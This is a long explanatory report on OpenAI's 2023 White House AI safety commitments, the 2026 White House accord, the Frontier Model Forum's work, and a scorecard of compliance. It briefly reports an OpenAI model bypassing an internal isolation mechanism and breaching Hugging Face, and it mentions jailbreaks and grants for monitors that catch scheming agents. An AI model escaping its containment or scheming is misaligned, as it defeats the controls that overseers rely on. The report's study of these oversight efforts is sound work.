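# OpenAI's July 2023 White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

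## What OpenAI pledged in July 2023, and whether the pledge still stands

On 21 July 2023 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, published a post titled "Moving AI governance forward". It listed eight voluntary commitments that OpenAI and six other companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft) made at the White House that day about how they would test, secure, label and report on their most advanced AI models. Five days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), an industry body for AI safety. Neither announcement is legally binding. Both concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the most capable so far, though the two documents set the threshold slightly differently.

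In July 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was four months old, and Congress had passed no law on what a company must do before releasing such a system. President Biden's administration instead invited AI companies to make voluntary commitments. It had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in May, and it consulted twenty other governments about the commitments, according to its fact sheet, which is still available in a policy archive as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration also announced in the fact sheet that it was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation, so it presented the commitments from the start as a first step.

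Most of OpenAI's post repeats the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the short section it wrote itself, OpenAI promised to keep refining governance practices for highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and to fund research useful to regulators, such as ways of assessing dangerous capabilities. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, said that policymakers in many countries were considering new laws and that the commitments "contribute specific and concrete practices to that ongoing discussion". By her account, the pledges were meant to inform lawmakers as well as to make promises to the public, so it is fair to ask how specific and concrete they were.

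### The eight commitments

The companies first promised to red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them fail or do harm in order to find dangers before users do. Their own staff and independent experts would red-team "all major public releases of new models within scope", with particular attention to five areas: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; hacking; the effects of giving a model tools or control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. The companies also promised to do further safety research and publicly disclose their testing procedures.

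The administration's fact sheet referred to testing systems "before their release", but those words do not appear in the full commitment that OpenAI reprinted, so the timing of these tests is not entirely clear. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O’Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the companies did not explain how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one.

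The second commitment covers information sharing, among companies and with governments, about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Companies firmly commit only to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards, and OpenAI could point to the Forum within a week. The sharing itself is worded as optional, since such a body "can" help its members exchange information.

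The third commitment is to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Companies must limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a suitably secure environment. The next commitment covers bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. The companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to add their AI systems to a bounty programme they already had. It is unclear whether a company that chose the second option would have to pay for reports of a model's bad behaviour, or only for reports of ordinary software bugs.

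Fifth, the companies agreed to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. They could use provenance data (information attached to an image, video or recording that says which system made it), a watermark (a signal hidden in the content itself), or both. The data or watermark must identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Companies must also build a tool for checking whether an item came from their system. Content that nobody would mistake for reality is exempt, as are the default voices of AI assistants. Text also appears to be exempt, since Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the announcement referred broadly to AI-generated content while the detailed commitment covers only audio and visual material. The commitment applies only to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and it sets no deadline for developing that system.

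The sixth commitment is to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. OpenAI's version of this report is the system card, which it publishes with a model to describe the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Each report should include the safety evaluations, the limitations that affect appropriate use, the model's effects on risks such as unfairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. They did not promise to publish by release day.

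The last two commitments are much looser. The seventh commits companies to prioritizing research on societal risks and "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children. The eighth commits them to supporting AI systems that could help with tasks such as addressing climate change, detecting cancer and countering cyber threats, and to supporting education and training for students and workers.

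An outsider can check whether a company has joined a forum, run a bounty, published a report with the listed contents, or attached an identifier to an image. The duties on model weights are just as concrete, but only people inside the company, or an auditor it admits, can see whether it meets them. "Empowering" a team is harder to check because it is hard to describe what would violate that promise. Researchers who later scored the companies first had to divide each commitment into indicators, which are yes-or-no tests of a single practice.

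### Which models the pledge covers

A scope clause near the top of the text limits the commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It names GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the frontier in July 2023, so these commitments did not cover GPT-4 itself. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) concluded that the commitments would cover only the next generation of models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, wrote that they also seemed to leave out systems with a narrower range of capabilities than GPT-4.

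Suppose that OpenAI releases three models in one week after July 2023: a new flagship that outperforms GPT-4 in every area, a smaller and cheaper variant of it, and an update to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The pledge covers the flagship, but it doesn't cover the update unless the update somehow makes GPT-3.5 more powerful than GPT-4.

It is harder to say whether the commitments cover the cheaper variant. If the threshold is fixed at the July 2023 frontier, the variant is covered once it surpasses GPT-4, even if it is far weaker than the flagship. More and more models then come under the commitments as the technology improves, including, by now, small and inexpensive ones. If "current" instead means current at the time of each release, the variant is never covered, because a stronger model is always on sale alongside it. The list of named products supports the fixed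 threshold, but a company that preferred the moving one could point to the word "current".

The signatories specified no test for "overall more powerful", so it is unclear whether the commitments cover a model that reasons better than GPT-4 but writes worse. Even a model above the threshold can escape particular duties, because the red-teaming pledge covers only "major" releases of "new" models and the reporting pledge covers only "significant" ones. Each company decides for itself whether a release fits these descriptions, and it could say that a substantial update to GPT-4 fits neither.

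The commitments on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, labelling and reporting apply only to models in scope. Information sharing and the two broad closing commitments don't have that limit, but joining a forum is the only duty among them that an outsider could readily check.

Eight more companies, among them IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, signed a reworded version in September 2023. That version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models that improve on "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The change was sensible, because a company whose best model was well behind GPT-4 could have signed the July text without its next several releases being covered. It would have made little difference to OpenAI at the time, as OpenAI's best model was also the industry's. The later text was looser in other ways. It made red-teaming subject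 to privacy law and contractual obligations, and it applied the five areas of attention only "where relevant" to a model's capabilities and use.

### How long it lasts, and who checks

The companies wrote that they "intend" to keep the commitments until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" take effect. They did not specify whose regulations count, how much overlap is substantial, or who decides, and they set out no procedure for withdrawing.

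None of the eight commitments has a deadline, although the administration described the companies as acting "immediately". The text sets no penalties, and no agency received the job of collecting evidence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also found no terms on enforcement or compliance. A public promise can still have legal consequences in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers. But the commission would need to show that a company had broken its promise, and much of the wording makes that difficult.

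### Reception in 2023

Supporters valued the commitments mainly because they could start at once. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights told VentureBeat that they were "an important first step", and praised testing before release as better than waiting for problems to appear among the public. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, thought that even voluntary efforts help organisations learn how to structure themselves for governance. Another argument was flexibility, since the signatories called safety evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry" and a statute that fixed the methods of 2023 might have become outdated. Few supporters thought the commitments were enough. Barrett wanted Congress to legislate promptly, and Mustafa Suleyman, whose company Inflection had signed, called the announcement a "small but positive first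 step".

The most detailed criticism came from Morar and Trivedi (2023), two analysts at New America's Open Technology Institute. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, they gave the companies some credit for "reasonably detailed statements of intent" but found them vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. They asked for target dates, interim reporting, independent audits and agreed consequences for failure. They also objected that companies would consult civil society only at their own discretion. Discussing the duration clause, they said American legislation might be a long time coming, and that prediction has held up well. Ee and O'Brien were unsure whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

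Critics also complained that the companies had promised what they already did. This is partly true of OpenAI, which had published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023 and opened a bug bounty in April, before the July pledge. Writing down an existing practice still has some value, because a company that later drops it breaks a public promise. But compliance alone is weak evidence that the pledge changed OpenAI's behaviour.

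### The pledge after Biden

President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarises the order as chiefly a set of directions to the federal government. The rescission did not end the July 2023 commitments, which were promises by companies and drew no authority from the order. Neither the government nor OpenAI withdrew them, and a technology policy database entry, Digital Policy Alert's *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists them as "adopted".

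OpenAI has not been explicit about whether it still stands by the commitments. After the November 2024 election, the news site FedScoop asked sixteen signatories whether they would keep them. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports three plain answers: Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. An OpenAI spokesperson did not answer yes or no, but said the company was committed to working with the Trump administration, as it had been with Biden's, and pointed to two posts by its chief executive, Sam Altman, one of them on keeping America's lead in AI. Several other companies were equally evasive, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

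The only other way the pledge could have ended is through its duration clause, and no federal statute has triggered that clause. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The act overlaps with the pledges on testing, reporting and the security of model weights. But it concentrates on catastrophic risks and has no counterpart to the pledges on labelling images, paying bounties or studying bias, so it is hard to argue that it covers "substantially the same issues".

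The European Union's AI Act is a better match. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and secure their models, and other provisions deal with marking synthetic content. But an American administration negotiated the 2023 commitments while promising American legislation, which suggests that the signatories had American law in mind, although they did not write that down. If OpenAI did invoke the European act, binding duties would already have replaced its pledges on testing and labelling, at least in Europe. The practical loss would be the pledges without a clear legal equivalent, such as bounties.

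On the more natural reading, then, the pledge still stands, as a statement of intent that OpenAI has neither renounced nor clearly reaffirmed.

### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI signed a second set of White House commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the 2026 accord). Its president, Greg Brockman, signed alongside the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection signed the July 2023 commitments but not the 2026 accord.

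The document fits on one page and bears its own title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". A wire report that reproduces much of it, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), lists four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
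- an internal team with the power to make sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Two of these layers go well beyond the 2023 commitments. The earlier text provided for outside experts to attack a model, but not for anyone to check whether the company kept its promises. The accord also covers models in training, whereas the 2023 duties on testing and reporting concern public releases. That difference had come to matter in practice. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, recalls that an OpenAI model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and breached the AI company Hugging Face. She also notes that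 the six companies already followed several of the practices, which is much the same complaint that critics made in 2023.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Internal and external red-teaming for major releases | Internal controls during training and deployment |
| Outside check on compliance | None | Independent auditor or evaluator |
| Role for the board | None | Independent committee |
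| Public reports on models | Yes, for significant new releases | Not among the four layers |
| Labels on AI-generated images and audio | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Expiry | When regulations cover substantially the same issues | None stated |
| Penalty | None | None |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that it states no consequences for companies that ignore it, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalising industry self-regulation. The signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they were committed to the steps whether or not the law required them. The accord therefore has no equivalent of the 2023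 duration clause.

The accord does have something closer to a supervisor, an AI task force that the White House set up. The task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on the deadlines that the accord had lacked. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on board review is weaker. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date and review compliance, according to the White House statement that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

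In 2023, Morar and Trivedi asked for audits and target dates, and three years later OpenAI has agreed to both. The audit has a start date, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them.

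## The Frontier Model Forum: what was promised and what it became

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft met the literal terms of the second White House commitment, on joining a body for shared safety standards, by founding the Forum. Their joint statement of 26 July 2023, published as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), does not mention the commitments, but the two texts overlap. The Forum's fourth objective was to support applications of AI to climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats, the same examples given in the eighth commitment.

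The announcement went further than the second commitment required, with promises specific enough to check.

### The plan of July 2023

The other three objectives were to advance safety research, to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies. The founders chose to focus on best practices, research and information sharing in the first year. They planned no work on climate or cancer, so the fourth objective had little support from the start.

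The Forum would identify the most important open research questions in AI safety and coordinate work on them. Its examples included adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack), mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check). It would focus first on a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks. It would also set up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information among companies, governments and others. The founders also promised a charter, arrangements for governance and funding, and an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds.

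Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to join in common projects. The post defined frontier models as large, versatile systems whose abilities go beyond those "currently present in the most advanced existing models". No deployed model can meet this definition if it is read literally, because a deployed model is itself an existing model. GPT-4 did not meet it in July 2023, so a literal reading would have excluded OpenAI along with every other organisation. The founders presumably meant the best models of the day and their successors.

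The Forum has since fixed its definition of a frontier model. For membership purposes, according to its *Our mission* page, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A company can therefore join if its best model is eight months behind the leader's, but not if it is eighteen months behind. The threshold rises as the technology improves. The definition only determines who can join, so it doesn't settle which models the White House commitments cover.

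### Who runs the Forum and who pays for it

In October 2023 the four companies appointed Chris Meserole, who had directed the Brookings Institution's work on AI and emerging technology, as the Forum's first executive director. The announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), repeated that an advisory board would follow "over the coming months". There is no public record of that board. The Forum's mission page mentions only the executive director and an operating board of members' representatives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company, including Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy. The October announcement also planned a separate committee, with independent experts, to help award research grants.

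The founders did arrange governance and funding. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, and its members fund it through fees. Its mission page refers readers to further material on governance but does not set out a charter. Revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about $500,000 per member that year. That is enough to pay for expert meetings and papers, but hardly enough to test frontier models.

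Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum said they had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safeguards into development. As of mid-2025, the criteria were more demanding than those in the 2023 post. The Forum's *Membership* page required companies to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, to show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and to fund the Forum for at least three years. Membership did not grow after Amazon and Meta joined. Meserole named the same six companies in the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, his June 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee. Nvidia and xAI, which signed the 2026 accord, were not among them.

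### Grants, and a library that never appeared

The October 2023 announcement also created the AI Safety Fund, which the July post had not promised. The fund had more than $10 million from the four companies and from donors including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

The companies called the fund an important part of fulfilling their White House pledge to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. That is a generous reading, because a grant to develop new evaluations may well uncover flaws, but it doesn't offer other people who find them a reward or a place to report them. OpenAI's own bug bounty addressed the pledge more directly.

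By the end of 2025 the fund had made two rounds of awards, $4 million to 12 recipients and then more than $5.2 million to 11. The second round took about a year, from a call for proposals in late 2024 to the awards in November 2025. During that time the fund's administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing, which left the Forum to run the fund itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than 100 proposals for those 11 grants. Among the recipients, the safety lab Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, or covertly pursue their own aims, and the University of Illinois is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer.

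These are useful projects, and universities and independent labs are doing much of the work. But the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024) limited funding to research on deployed versions of models. The money could help researchers find dangers in products already on sale, but not in models awaiting release, when a warning would be most useful. A little under $3 million of the fund's $12 million remained after the two rounds, before deducting any running costs, and the Forum has reserved it for narrowly defined projects.

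The rest of the research programme is harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to July 2026, lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. None of the titles suggests an agenda of the most important open questions. The library of evaluations and benchmarks, which was supposed to come first, is not listed either, and after three years there is no public trace of it.

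Instead, the Forum has a few benchmarks that it helped pay for, with limits on who may see them. The safety group SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get access to it. The research firm Nemesys Insights produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. At the end of 2025, the prompts' release still depended on a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

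The caution is reasonable, since a public test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on the answers. But it would not have stopped the Forum from publishing evaluations of honesty or bias. More likely, the Forum lost interest in such subjects. In a 2023 post, the Forum referred to "a wide range of potential risks". It now concentrates on severe threats to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, where most useful tests are sensitive.

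The Forum has dropped its objective on climate, cancer and cyber threats. The objective was still part of its mission in October 2023, but the Forum now lists only three mandates: best practices, safety science and information sharing. Only one of its publications, a November 2024 brief on using AI for cyber defence, clearly belongs to the dropped objective. Dropping it probably did little harm, because the member companies can build AI applications for these problems without an industry body, and a budget of $3 million goes further on fewer subjects.

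### Best practices on paper

The Forum has produced far more on best practices. It began in October 2023 with a common definition of red-teaming and some case studies. Later briefs covered the security of AI developers, ways of classifying safety tests, and when a model's biological knowledge should trigger further assessment or stronger safeguards. A March 2025 brief proposed that companies reporting the results of biological safety tests make some information public, share some only with trusted experts, and keep some private.

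The technical reports, which began in April 2025, cover frontier AI frameworks. These are documents in which a company identifies the severe risks its models could pose, sets capability thresholds that call for more scrutiny or safeguards, and explains how it will test whether a model has reached them. By February 2026 every member had published one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is only partly responsible for this, because the same report ties the frameworks to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of company pledges from 2024. But the Forum has given the companies a common vocabulary for writing and comparing their frameworks.

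The Forum's 18 briefs provide a common vocabulary but fall short of a common standard. Five have the word "preliminary" in their titles, and the Forum has announced no penalty for members that ignore its advice. Its newest product, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, comes closer to a standard. It presents a shared method for rating the danger of cyber jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The Forum is taking public comments on the framework until 21 December 2026.

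### Sharing information, mostly with each other

In October 2023 the companies said they were developing a process for telling one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. They signed an agreement in March 2025, twenty months after the Forum's launch. Legal work accounts for at least part of the delay, since competitors who exchange information about their products risk violating antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with members' experts and counsel on the agreement's scope and legal protections.

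The agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing is voluntary. If OpenAI discovered a jailbreak that might also work on Claude, for example, it could warn Anthropic confidentially but would not have to.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have used the arrangement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them strengthen their models. It gives no figures or specific cases, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI shares often or rarely. Some secrecy is unavoidable because people could use a published jailbreak, but a yearly count of reports would reveal nothing dangerous.

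In 2023 the founders promised a mechanism for sharing information among companies, governments and other stakeholders, but so far it has served only companies. When the Forum announced the agreement, it restricted sharing to member firms. Almost a year later, its progress update said that it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies and, "as needed", to build channels that include governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, describes how a developer might voluntarily and informally brief an agency about a new capability, and calls for clearer legal protection for responsible sharing. OpenAI can also talk to governments without the Forum, and it has agreements with government testers.

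### Is it a lobby?

On the day of the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described the Forum as possibly the AI industry's first real lobby and asked whether the companies would gain undue influence over the rules for their own products. Mark Fagan, a Harvard Kennedy School lecturer and author of a book on lobbying, told him that any organisation's attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. Fagan expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but still use it, because the companies know how their systems work and regulators "will always be behind". He thought policymakers, not the Forum, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

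The Forum says it provides public benefits and "does not engage in lobbying". Its public record partly supports this. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it sent five comments to the US government, nearly all on technical questions such as how to test models or secure AI agents, and in 2026 Meserole testified before Congress. American lobbying law largely exempts testimony and answers to public requests for comment. In Fagan's broader sense, both are still attempts to influence policy. Four of the Forum's six board members have titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs.

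The objection is stronger when applied to who writes the standards. An agency that wants to know where a dangerous level of biological capability begins can already turn to a Forum paper, which is based largely on the practice of the companies the agency would regulate. Such papers may be right, and few outsiders have the members' technical knowledge. But everyone on the operating board works for a member company, and the advisory board was the only promised body that would have brought other views into the Forum's strategy.

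### A second body, modelled on a brokers' regulator

By September 2026, three of the Forum's four founders were planning a separate standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokers and disciplines those who break them.

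Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their planned group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government, as The Information first reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

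Unlike the Forum, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary safety commitments, according to 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. That could fill one of the largest gaps in the July 2023 text, which left each company to interpret its own promises. The working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of that work.

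The comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The planned authority has no such law or supervisor, and the reports do not describe what it could do to a company that broke its rules. Without some enforcement power, it would be much like the Forum, but with better staffing and a narrower membership.

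Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian competitor Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His accusation has some basis, because the planned authority would help define which models count as frontier models and need assessment. But Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round of assessments, so the early burden would fall mostly on the founders. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create one to respond to public concern.

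The three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no report of a launch had appeared by early December. The 2026 accord's timetable requires OpenAI to hire an external auditor by 31 December, so it will probably have to choose one before the authority has certified any.

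## How outsiders scored OpenAI's compliance

OpenAI came first in the most detailed scorecard of the White House commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It received 25 of 30 possible points, or 83.3%. The average was 53% across sixteen companies: the seven original signatories, the eight that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The points reflect what OpenAI had published about itself by the end of 2024, and a few rest on thin evidence.

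### How the scorecard works

Wang and her three co-authors, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each drawn from a phrase in the text. For example, they split the pledge on model weights into three tests of whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs an insider threat programme, and limits access to staff who need it. They then wrote criteria for passing each test. A company could earn the point for limiting access only if its restrictions applied specifically to model weights, not just to its data or code.

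The scorers used the companies' own blog posts, technical reports, system cards and policies as evidence, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They excluded anything published after 31 December 2024 and anything from journalists, leaks or outside analysts. They thought relying on company documents was fairer because each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. When a test concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was the reasoning model o1.

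Two of the paper's four authors independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or 75.6%, and all four authors settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. The 117 disagreements averaged about seven per company. OpenAI finished one point ahead of Anthropic and two ahead of Google, so its first place depends on judgements that other careful readers might have made differently.

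### Where OpenAI gained and lost points

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | OpenAI's score | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 100% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 100% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | 67% | 23% |
| Bug bounties | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34% |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 71% | 64% |
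| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 75% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |

OpenAI scored above average on every commitment, with its largest leads on red-teaming and bug bounties. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks listed in the pledge. They were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to new models before and after release.

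The high average for labelling is misleading because the scorers gave full marks by default to companies whose models produce no sound or images, including Anthropic. OpenAI got no such default and earned its four points. A similar default explains why the paper contains two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. In the introduction, the software company Palantir is among those with no points, but in the detailed table it has full marks because it does not build frontier models. OpenAI's score is the same either way.

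OpenAI failed five tests, two of them on the public reporting pledge. The scorers found that o1's system card described several safety problems but not the model's limitations in general, and that OpenAI's usage policies listed prohibited uses without saying what the model was suitable for. Twelve of the sixteen companies passed each of these tests. These two failures are the most serious of the five, because public reporting is the only commitment that required companies to publish anything. Companies had promised to describe their models' limitations, whereas they might have good reasons not to disclose details of their security.

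The third failure was on insider threats, where OpenAI scored zero. The scorers cited a 2024 news article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but under their rules a news article could not have earned OpenAI the point even if it had described a complete programme. The zero therefore shows only that OpenAI had not published an account of such a programme.

OpenAI also failed to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team. It had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the scorers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection earned this point. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, the fifth that OpenAI missed. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the scorers ruled that it covered AI's capabilities and left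 out its nature, limitations and impact. That seems harsh, since the pledge was only to support initiatives of this kind.

### What the score leaves out

Because companies had promised to publish so little, a low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it. They praise Anthropic for a webpage that lists its actions alongside its promises. OpenAI has published progress reports too, but its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers its pledges at the international AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul, not its White House commitments.

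The method can also overstate a company's compliance. On the vaguest indicators, such as protecting children, the scorers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta earned that point by working with child-protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned it through similar partnerships and would have kept it regardless of any evidence about how ChatGPT treated young users. Because the scoring focused on flagship models, a company that published a thorough report on its flagship and nothing on its next release would also have lost no points.

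The scorers also seem to have applied some criteria unevenly. Work on society's greatest challenges had to serve the public rather than make money. They denied Amazon the point because its services to drug developers were commercial, but gave it to OpenAI for working with Color Health, a healthcare company, to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment. On education and training, they failed Nvidia because its certification for educators did not reach workers or the wider public, but passed OpenAI for a free course for schoolteachers. They were strict with OpenAI elsewhere, though, as with the education fund.

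Each indicator has equal weight, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts 3.5 times as much as bug bounties, with two. Weighting each commitment equally instead would make little difference at the top, where OpenAI would have 85% and Anthropic 77%.

The gap between Forum members and other companies is much larger. The six members averaged 74.4%, and the ten other companies averaged 40.7%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring method, because one indicator rewards sharing information with others and another rewards belonging to a body that shares information about risks. All six members earned both points, and for OpenAI the scorers cited only its Forum membership as evidence. That was generous, since the members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, after the study's cut-off date. Even without these two indicators, the members average 72.6% and the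 other companies 42.1%.

Joining the Forum did not necessarily make companies behave better. Its members include the developers of the most capable models, who already had more reason to test for dangerous abilities. All six members also signed the commitments in the first round, and first-round companies averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September 2023. But Inflection, the only first-round company outside the Forum, scored 36.7%.

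### The disputed points for bug bounties

A year after the pledge, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rated companies' safety efforts for AI Lab Watch, criticised OpenAI's bug bounty, saying it excluded problems with the company's models, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Wang and her colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for the bounty.

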